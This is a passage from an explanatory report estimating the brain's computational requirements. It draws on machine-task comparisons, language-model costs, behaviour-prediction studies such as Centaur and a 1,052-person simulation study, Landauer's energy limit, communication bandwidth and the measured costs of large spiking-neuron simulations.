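| 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The factor of 10 roughly covers the difference in resolution, since the network takes in about 150,000 numbers and the optic nerve has a million fibres. The factor of 100 covers the extra computation used by a larger network that copes better with everyday photographs. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000. People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, including particular ones such as their own mug. The best networks of 2020 used about 300 times as much computation to find several objects in a scene as to name one.

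Using 7% of V1 and the middle factor of 100 gives a total between 5 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But the share of spiking that a model can predict is not the same as the share of capacity devoted to a task, and it isn't clear that the share of capacity exists as a number. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He concludes only that estimates far above 10^17 FLOP/s require rather extreme guesses, which weakly suggests that his range isn't much too low.

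### Drexler's comparisons

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the method to several tasks in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The table also includes an older estimate by Ray Kurzweil, as quoted by Carlsmith.

| Task | Machine's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images a second | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
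| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating a sentence a second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 |

Drexler presented the shares as plausible values and invited readers to substitute their own. He argued that 10^15 FLOP/s very likely equals or exceeds the brain's capacity, because otherwise a series of seemingly substantial tasks would each have to use an implausibly small share of that capacity. For speech, the share would have to be less than a millionth.

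That argument is persuasive for any one task, but the tasks are a biased sample. Drexler could only use tasks that machines already did in 2019, and machines tend to master the tasks that need less computation first. The systems also did less than the names of their tasks suggest. By his own account, the translation program had a very limited grasp of meaning, and a human translator's brain does much more than match sentences.

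The functional method is misleading when the benchmark is a task the brain does badly. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head occupies many neurons for minutes, while a computer does it in one operation, so using multiplication as the benchmark would make the brain look very weak. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a better test, because evolution had good reason to make the brain efficient at it.

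### What a conversation costs in 2026

A language model does a much larger share of what people do than any of these programs. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each of its parameters, the numbers fixed in training, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Qwen3.5-27B, a model with freely downloadable weights, has 27 billion parameters according to its name, so one token takes

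2 × 2.7 × 10^10 = 5.4 × 10^10 FLOP

To keep up with human speech at about 150 words a minute, the model has to produce 3.3 tokens a second, if three words make about four tokens. That takes 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a five-thousandth of 10^15 FLOP/s. At one byte per parameter, the model also needs 27 gigabytes of memory, thousands of times less than a brain model that stores one byte per synapse.

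This estimate leaves out the computation needed to relate each new token to earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation. The model also has to process its input before it can answer, which for a 6,500-word transcript takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOP, or half a second at 10^15 FLOP/s. Many models generate hidden reasoning before they reply, and each hidden token takes as much computation as a spoken one. But Qwen3.5-27B would have to generate more than 5,000 hidden tokens for each spoken one to use 10^15 FLOP/s. Developers don't publish the sizes of the strongest models, but one that used a trillion parameters for each token would still need only about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s at speaking speed.

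With this much computation, computers now hold conversations on almost any subject, translate, explain and write working programs. If these tasks amount to even 1% of what a brain does, the functional method gives about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The estimate would exceed 10^15 FLOP/s only if they amounted to less than 0.02%. Conversation is much better evidence than image classification was, because it draws on many abilities at once.

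The comparison is still imperfect because language models and brains do different things. A language model covers more facts and languages than any person knows, but it has no body to steer and its parameters don't change during a conversation, whereas a person learns all day. The compute budget also excludes training. But the comparison does show that a great deal of human-level behaviour can be produced with less than 10^15 FLOP/s and without modelling any neurons.

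### Predicting choices without modelling a brain

Language models have made progress both in holding a good conversation, which is a generic human ability, and in behaving as people in particular circumstances do, including making the same mistakes. The second is closer to the purpose of a brain simulation.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it on plain-text descriptions of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They kept the original parameters fixed and added 0.15% more, which they trained. Training took about five days on a single AI chip. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

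Binz and colleagues' main test used participants who weren't in the training data. For each choice, the model took what the person had done so far in the experiment as input and gave a probability to every option. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the person's actual choice, so lower is better. The average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

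Centaur also outperformed the alternatives when the experiments were changed. It did so on a version of a well-known task that used magic carpets instead of spaceships searching for treasure, which was not in its training data, and on a gambling task with three options instead of two. Binz and colleagues deliberately kept logic problems out of the training data, but Centaur still did better on them than plain Llama, scoring 1.65 against 1.92 (lower is better).

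A model that is always given a person's last choice can predict the next one well even if its behaviour would soon diverge from the person's when run on its own. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on its own choices in three experiments. In one, people differ in whether they plan ahead or repeat choices that were rewarded, and Centaur's runs showed a similar mixture of strategies. This is good evidence that Centaur resembles people in general, but a model can reproduce the range of behaviour in a population without matching any particular person.

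Critics mostly object to the larger claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the possibility that it succeeds by learning patterns specific to its dataset. Someone who only wants to reproduce behaviour can accept the first criticism, but the second is more serious, because a model that has learned such patterns may fail in situations unlike those in the dataset. Changing the cover story or adding a third option is a fairly mild test of whether Centaur does.

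### A thousand people and their imitations

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

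In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, receives what a participant has said and predicts the rest. Park and colleagues removed from its input the questions it had to predict, along with survey questions that the interview had more or less asked already. They also tried Qwen3.5-27B, with and without fine-tuning on other participants' answers. The table shows how often each method picked the same survey answer as the participant.

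| Method | What it knew about the person | Answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | Nothing | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and surveys | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | Demographics | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | Interview and surveys | 75.2% |
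| The same person two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this means 85% of the rate at which people reproduce their own answers, not 85% of answers right. The best result in the table is about 95% by the same measure, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. A more informative measure is how far a method gets from the score of the most common answer towards the person's own consistency. Demographics cover about 5% of that distance, the interview 50%, and the fine-tuned model with full information 79%.

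The person's own consistency isn't an upper limit on a program's accuracy either. Suppose Ruth gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time. She will agree with herself on a retest only 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a program that always gave her usual answer would be right 88% of the time. Comparing a program with the person's retest consistency may therefore understate how much the program could still improve.

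The simulations became more individual with full information. Given only a person's demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Given the interview and surveys, it agreed with that simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time. Its predictions of personality traits also improved, from a correlation of 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 for people's own retests.

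The simulations did much worse on the economic games, in which people decide, for example, how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gives 0.28. So a program can predict fairly well what someone would say and still be poor at predicting what they would do with money. The simulations also exaggerated the effects in the five experiments, by a factor of almost five even with full information.

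Some successors predict groups instead of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model that predicts how groups answer surveys, runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. On questions from the kinds of survey it had trained on, about 6% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, which is as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5. On new kinds of question, Claude was more accurate, with about 3% against the model's 5%. But even perfect group predictions would not help predict Ruth's answers, because many different sets of individuals can produce the same percentages.

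None of these tests comes close to the personalised Turing test. *Identity from the Outside* makes the same criticism of the interview study, which compared recorded answers. No judges, let alone close relatives, talked with the simulations, and nobody followed them over months. The results support the claim that software can match much observable behaviour without biological detail, but they don't establish that it can match everything one person would say and do.

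### Missing data or missing computation

One explanation for the remaining gap is that the programs have too little information about each person. By Park and colleagues' count, the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in another four. For the other half, the program has to rely mostly on what similar people tend to think. The fine-tuned model loses 13 points when it gets demographics instead of the interview and surveys, whereas switching from Qwen3.5-27B to Claude Opus 5.5 gains less than four. If this explanation is right, extra FLOP/s won't help, because computation can't recover facts about a person that nobody recorded.

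More of the same data might not help much either. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They suggest adding records of what people do, such as everyday computer use. A scan of Ruth's brain would be a far richer source if anyone could interpret it.

The other explanation is that the programs don't do the right computation on the data they have, and the economic games are the best evidence for it. People's choices in the games were consistent enough to predict, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sessions. Yet the simulations tracked individual choices less closely when given the interview and surveys than when given demographics alone. Missing data can't easily explain why extra information made the predictions worse. The simulated players' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money, and richer information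 didn't correct this.

That doesn't show that the programs need more FLOP/s. They may need different training, and fine-tuning did reduce the average error to 0.24, though mostly by producing the same answer for nearly everyone. A better test would vary only model size and keep the information about each person fixed. Claude and Qwen differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of size.

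Over longer periods, missing computation seems the more likely problem. A simulation of Ruth that only reads a transcript can take in new experiences as more text, but its parameters stay the same, and nothing in it corresponds to the way a bad winter or a new friendship would gradually change her. Nobody has a machine that reproduces such changes for a particular person, so the functional method has nothing to scale up from.

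## Limits set by energy and communication

Counting the brain's parts and comparing it with machines both require guesses about how the brain works. Physics might set a ceiling without those guesses, because a brain that runs on 20 watts can do only a limited amount of computation each second, whatever its method. Some physical ceilings are too high to be useful. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could do at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Landauer's principle, which concerns the energy needed to erase information, gives a ceiling low enough to be useful.

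### The energy needed to erase a bit

Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Nothing in the cell now shows which it held before. But the basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, as heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum amount in 1961:

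energy per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain gets rid of its heat through the blood and skull, so the relevant temperature is about 310 kelvin even on a cold day. Erasing one bit then takes at least

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

and 20 watts can pay for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. The real maximum must be lower, since by loose estimates about 40% of the brain's energy goes on upkeep, such as making proteins.

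Sandberg starts from the same 20 watts but gets 1.6 × 10^22, because he puts the minimum at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that figure with the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301), so he probably used the wrong logarithm.

The correction also affects Sandberg's comparison with neuron models. He divides the limit among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each and gets 20 million operations per second per synapse, about 17 times what a Hodgkin–Huxley model of one compartment needs. With the natural logarithm, the limit is only 7 times what the model needs. If each FLOP erased eight bits, an ideal 20-watt computer could not quite run such a model at every synapse. Sandberg concludes that synapses are fairly efficient computers. That follows only if a synapse does as much useful computation as it takes to solve the equations that describe it. This is doubtful, because a physical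 system such as a hurricane can take a lot of computation to simulate without doing useful computation itself.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it loses information. With 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits, so 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second allow at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient digital design for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases 512 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

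These figures are upper limits on what an ordinary computer could do with the brain's energy. They would apply to the brain too if it did ordinary arithmetic, but nobody knows whether it does. Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy here. Suppose each brick takes a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but if it is steel, the weight of the mortar doesn't show how many bricks could replace it.

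The energy ceiling gives a limit on FLOP/s only if the brain erases at least one bit, on average, for each useful operation, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. Even then, the limit applies only to doing the brain's tasks, and a simulation of every molecule in a brain could need far more FLOP/s.

The assumption about erasure doesn't always hold, because a computer can avoid erasing bits. If it adds 58 and 23 and stores only the answer, 81, it loses the original numbers. But it can keep the 58 as well and recover the 23 by subtraction, so no information is lost. A computer can do any computation in reversible steps like this one. It needs extra memory for the intermediate results, and extra time to run the steps backwards and clear that memory, but the overhead is fairly small. In principle, a brain could therefore do an enormous amount of computation while erasing almost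 nothing.

Carlsmith groups the arguments against this possibility into algorithmic and hardware arguments. According to the algorithmic arguments, useful information processing tends to discard information. The physicist Jess Riedel gave the example of a rock flying at someone's head, where trillions of photons reach the eye and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. Another physicist, Jared Kaplan, expected roughly one erasure per operation in any computing system, because programs rarely do much with a bit before discarding it. Many theories of the brain also involve erasure, since a neuron's voltage resets after each spike.

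Paul Christiano did not find this kind of argument convincing. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he did not regard irreversible operations as more natural than reversible ones. If proteins could multiply large matrices without erasing information, evolution might have used them from the start, and such multiplications would be just as useful for learning. He thought the better objection was that such hardware is extremely hard to build.

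### How far neurons are from the minimum

A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts lose almost no heat, and neurons lose a lot. The table compares the energy used in several events with Landauer's minimum. The figures for synapses and spikes come from a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, which Sandberg quotes. TOP500 lists LineShine's power consumption as 42 megawatts.

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the minimum | Events per second on 20 watts |
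|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, at the minimum | 3 × 10^-21 | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| Using one molecule of ATP | 10^-19 | 30 | 2 × 10^20 |
| One spike crossing one synapse | 10^-14 | 3 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^15 |
| One FLOP on a V100 chip (2017) | 3 × 10^-12 | 10^9 | 7 × 10^12 |
| One 64-bit FLOP on LineShine | 2 × 10^-11 | 6 × 10^9 | 10^12 |
| One spike in one neuron | 10^-10 | 3 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 |

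On these figures, the brain has enough energy for about 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second. Reproducing them at 100 FLOPs each, Carlsmith's upper figure, would take 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A simulation would need 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s only if each event took more than three million FLOPs to reproduce.

Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion from the information lost when neurons spike. In a simple network model by Monteforte and Wolf, each spike loses about one bit of information about the network's earlier state. At one spike per second in each of 10^11 neurons, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second, for which Landauer's minimum is 3 × 10^-10 watts. The brain uses nearly 10^11 times that much power. This estimate counts only information lost through spiking, so it would miss any computation inside cells.

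The argument could fail mainly because of that hidden computation. Protein-making machinery comes within about a factor of ten of Landauer's limit, according to a study by Kempes and colleagues that Carlsmith cites. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought the brain might contain nearly reversible processes that help it compute, though he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are attempting. Nearly reversible processes of this kind are unlikely because the brain is warm, its parts are large, it has to make its signals strong enough to overcome noise, and it relies on chemicals spreading by diffusion, which always increases disorder.

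Christiano was willing to bet that the brain uses at least 10 ATP molecules for as much useful computation as one FLOP. With at most 2 × 10^20 molecules available per second, that gives a limit of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This is 350 times lower than the Landauer ceiling, but it rests on an expert's judgement about chemistry rather than a law of physics. Carlsmith admits that the arguments he finds strongest don't depend much on Landauer's principle, but they still support his view that the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

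Estimates of the power a computer would need to match the brain are even less informative. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the brain's capacity would need more than 10 terawatts, close to the power consumption of all humanity. Sandberg calculated that this figure assumes about 4 × 10^20 operations per second at the average efficiency of computers then in use. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a computer as efficient as LineShine would need 19 kilowatts.

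### Counting messages instead of operations

Sending signals over long distances takes up much of the brain's energy and volume, and is easier to measure than computation because most of these signals are spikes. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compared communication in brains and computers, using traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the TEPS benchmark, a supercomputer builds a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges, and searches outwards from one point until it has followed every edge it can reach. The score mostly reflects how fast the machine can move data.

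A brain can't run this test, but one can treat each neuron as a point, each synapse as an edge, and each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The fastest machine at the time reached 0.23 × 10^14, just inside this range. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the range to FLOP/s using eight supercomputers, which did about 530 FLOPs for each edge they could traverse. If the brain had the same ratio, it would do the equivalent of about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

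The figure converted from TEPS isn't very independent of other estimates of computation, although AI Impacts regards the TEPS estimate as a fairly independent check on them. The number of traversals is the same count of spikes arriving at synapses that other estimates use. The conversion multiplies this count by 530, a ratio that comes from the design of eight machines. Carlsmith instead allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike for the synapse's response, a range that at least comes from models of what synapses do. AI Impacts did not investigate whether the brain has a ratio similar to the machines'.

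The ratio varies even among computers. Christiano points out that AI chips do more computation per byte moved than traditional processors, so the brain's estimated FLOP/s would depend on the generation of hardware chosen.

The test network also differs from a brain. It has up to 2 × 10^12 points with about 32 edges each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with several thousand connections each. The network's edges are random, which makes them slow to follow, but many of the brain's connections are local. A spike may also carry more information than one traversal, because its timing can carry information. If a neuron fires about once a second and other cells can detect the time to the nearest millisecond, each spike can carry up to log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) gives a similar maximum. A thousandfold increase in precision, to the nearest microsecond,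 would only double this to about 20 bits.

Christiano used the 10 bits to compare the brain with a V100. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The chip moves 10 times the first figure to and from its own memory and 300 times the second to other chips. He argued that if all we know about two computers is that they are similar in one respect, the best guess is that they are similar in others. This would put the brain at or below the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

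But other known facts about the brain point to different totals. Carlsmith notes that matching the brain's memory, at one byte per synapse, would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. The same reasoning would then put the brain at 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The count of messages is more useful without the conversion. A computer that simulates every neuron and passes on every spike must deliver at least 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 messages per second to keep up with the brain, however little arithmetic it does.

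### Ten bits per second

The brain's output is tiny by comparison. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a skilled typist who copies two words a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit of information:

2 words per second × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

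Other tasks give similar results. In blindfold speedcubing, contestants study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds. There are about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, which gives a rate of 12 bits per second. Most of the activities in their survey fall between 5 and 20 bits per second, and the fastest, recognising objects, reaches 30 to 50. By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

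Zheng and Meister treat the low rate as a puzzle, because a single cortical neuron can send about 10 bits per second by itself, and nobody has explained why the brain needs billions of them. They don't conclude that a machine could do the same work with very little computation, although Sandberg mentions people who argue that the brain's tiny conscious bandwidth is what matters.

The number of bits going in and out of a system doesn't show how much computation happens in between. For example, factoring RSA-240, an 800-bit number, took 900 processor-years, or about 6 × 10^19 clock cycles. At 10 bits per second, a person could take in the number within 80 seconds and give one of its two prime factors, about 400 bits, in another 40. To factor it within those two minutes by the same method, a machine would need to run at 5 × 10^17 cycles per second. Factoring also doesn't have to erase any bits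 in principle, because a product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, and multiplying them gives back the original number.

Much of the brain's activity also doesn't directly process input or produce output. *The restless brain* reports that in the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes, fewer than 10% of the synapses carry incoming visual information. Measuring a person's input and output doesn't show how much computation the other synapses do.

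Critics mostly question what the 10 bits leave out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the case for conscious tasks was "pretty airtight", but that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2024). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that recording the positions of just 14 groups of joints ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second. This must overstate the information involved, because joints move together and their current positions largely predict the next ones.

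Zheng and Meister deliberately leave such movements out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that their rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, so it counts which key a typist hits but not how hard. That is reasonable for a typing test, but a simulation of Ruth that has to convince her family in person would need her walk, pauses and tone of voice. The bit rate, like the FLOP/s, therefore depends on what the simulation has to reproduce.

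The low rate does limit how much anyone can learn about Ruth from a typed conversation. At 10 bits per second, an hour of her answers contains at most 36,000 bits (4.5 kilobytes), which is far too little to determine the strengths of 10^14 synapses.

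## What large brain simulations have cost to run

Since 2005, several groups have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, which gives us measurements to compare with the paper estimates. Speed is usually reported as the slowdown, the number of seconds a computer needs to simulate one second of brain activity. At a slowdown of 100, Ruth's hour of questions would take just over four days.

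### From 27 processors to a whole supercomputer

Izhikevich ran one of the earliest human-scale models in 2005. It had 10^11 neurons and nearly 10^15 synapses, and one simulated second took 50 days on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. In 2008 he and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman published a much smaller model of the cortex and thalamus, with a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. Each simulated second took about a minute on 60 processors.

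In 2009, IBM researchers used 147,456 processor cores of a Blue Gene/P supercomputer to simulate 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 × 10^12 synapses, more than a cat's cortex contains. The simulation ran 643 times slower than real time at an average firing rate of one spike per second, and the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate. Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project called IBM's comparison with a cat a hoax, because the model's neurons were single points. In 2013, a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.7 billion neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain. Simulating one second took 40 minutes and required about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of memory.

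*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that Fudan University's Digital Brain simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, and 4.78 × 10^13 synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). With neurons firing seven times a second on average, one simulated second took 65 seconds. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says a run covering about five minutes of brain activity ran 120 times slower than real time. A higher firing rate might explain the difference. At 120 times slower than real time, five minutes takes ten hours, or 140,000 GPU-hours. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, that is about $280,000, and Ruth's hour would cost $3.4 million.

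In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated the same number of neurons, with 10^14 synapses, on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes (the linked computers that make up the machine). The main part of the run took about 50 minutes, but they don't state how much brain activity it covered, so its slowdown relative to real time is unknown. If the nodes drew as much power as they do on the Linpack test, the run used about 28 megawatt-hours, enough to power a 20-watt brain for 160 years.

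Other groups have used more detailed neurons or wiring in smaller networks. In 2025, a team including researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, using compartment models of the neurons. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision, each represented by one square millimetre of tissue.

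| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | Simple spiking | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008 | 10^6 | 5 × 10^8 | Simple spiking, several compartments | 60 processors | 60 |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 8.9 × 10^12 | Point neurons | 147,456 cores | 643 × firing rate |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 10^13 | Integrate-and-fire | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
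| Digital Brain, 2022 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 120 |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 × 10^6 | 2.4 × 10^10 | Integrate-and-fire | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^10 | Compartment models | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 | Integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes | not stated |

Golosio and colleagues also calculate that JUPITER, a German supercomputer, could run a network of 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, about the size of the human cortex. This is a projection, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes it as already demonstrated. The team's largest measured run simulated 230 million neurons and 2.59 × 10^12 synapses on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

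Neuromorphic machines, whose chips imitate the layout of nervous tissue, are still well below human scale. Zanichelli and colleagues list Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron. About 75 such machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but nearly 800 would be needed for 10^14 synapses. They can also be slow. A standard model of a small patch of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons, ran 20 times slower than real time on the SpiNNaker machine with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, according to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). SpiNNaker's designers had built it for steps of 1 millisecond, and it reached real time only after researchers redistributed the synaptic work to suit that particular model.

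### Operations per synapse

The macaque run gives enough information to compare a real machine with the budgets from 2008 and 2020. It used NVIDIA's V100 chips, which can do about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. (The figure of 10^14 applies to 16-bit matrix multiplication.) The arithmetic available for each simulated second was therefore:

32 chips × 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s × 15 seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10^15 FLOP

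With 2.42 × 10^10 synapses, the simulation needed computing capacity of about 280,000 FLOPs per synapse per simulated second. The figure in the 2008 roadmap's spiking row is 10,000, from ten FLOPs at each of 1,000 steps. Carlsmith's 2020 budget for spikes arriving at synapses is between 0.1 and 100. By this measure, the simulation needed at least 28 times as much computing capacity as the 2008 estimate and 2,800 times as much as the 2020 one.

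The model's equations needed less than a ten-thousandth of the chips' capacity. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes about ten FLOPs per step, and the simulation used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each neuron needed about 100,000 FLOPs per simulated second, or about 17 for each of its 5,900 synapses. If the average neuron fires three times a second and each arriving spike takes two FLOPs, the spikes add another six per synapse, for a total of about 23 FLOPs per synapse per simulated second.

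The short time steps explain some of the gap between this run and the paper estimates. With steps of 1 millisecond, the neurons would have needed less than two FLOPs per synapse instead of 17. But even 23 is within Carlsmith's range. His budget seems about right for the arithmetic in a network of point neurons, though it greatly understates the hardware that people currently need to run one.

Each time step took 1.5 milliseconds of real time. At peak speed, a V100 could have finished its share of the arithmetic in under a microsecond. For the rest of the step, each chip was looking up synapses in memory, exchanging spikes with other chips or waiting for those chips. Golosio and colleagues identify communication between computers as the main bottleneck in simulating large networks of point neurons.

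The Digital Brain and the macaque model both took roughly 20 nanoseconds of GPU time per synapse per simulated second. The match is partly luck, since the chips and programs differ, and the Digital Brain doesn't store its synapses individually. At that rate, running 10^14 synapses in real time would take two million GPUs, even if adding chips caused no further delays.

Izhikevich's 2005 run used far less processing capacity per synapse. If his 27 processors ran at 3 billion cycles a second, they went through 3.5 × 10^17 cycles in 50 days, or about 350 per synapse. That total is between the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17, and the roadmap's printed 10^18 for a spiking network, though a cycle isn't exactly a FLOP. Because there were so few processors, they spent little time waiting for data from each other. Spreading the work over thousands of chips makes a simulation much faster but wastes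 much more of their capacity.

Estimates made on paper are closer to the computation used by actual simulations when the neurons are detailed. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. It took 32 seconds to simulate one second, so each simulated second required 2.3 × 10^17 FLOPs, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. This is about twice the direct count of 1.3 × 10^10 for the detailed layer-5 cell. If all 86 billion human neurons needed as much, the total would be 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is between the roadmap's printed 10^22 for electrophysiology and the corrected 10^21. The agreement is better than for the macaque simulation partly because 7.31 × 10^15 is an estimate of the speed the program achieved, whereas the macaque calculation used the chips' peak speed. On Fugaku, the achieved speed was about 1.5% of the peak.

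### Why the processors wait

CerebroSim sustained 2.444 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. That is close to LineShine's score on HPCG, a benchmark in which the machine spends much of its time fetching data.

When a neuron fires, the program has to find its few thousand synapses and update the cells they connect to. In a large simulation these cells are scattered across many processors, so each processor may look up only a few synapses per spike. Memory works fastest when a program reads long, continuous blocks, but here the program reads a few bytes at a time from separate places and does only one or two operations on them.

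The processors also have to exchange data on which neurons have fired. In CerebroSim, the average message was 357 bytes, but network links typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to reach full speed. Sent separately, these messages would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled messages going in the same direction. They also took advantage of the time signals take to travel along axons. A spike in the model takes 76 time steps on average to arrive, so the program can send most spikes ahead of time, while the processors are still calculating. This improved the program's performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication software.

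If two processors in the same computer try to add a spike's effect to the same neuron at once, one of the additions may be lost. Many programs prevent this by making one processor wait. CerebroSim instead gives each processor its own set of neurons that no other processor may change.

Every processor usually has to finish a step before any can start the next, so the slowest one limits the speed of the whole simulation. In the Digital Brain, this was the GPU whose computation took longest. The work is hard to divide evenly because some brain regions have more active neurons and more connections than others.

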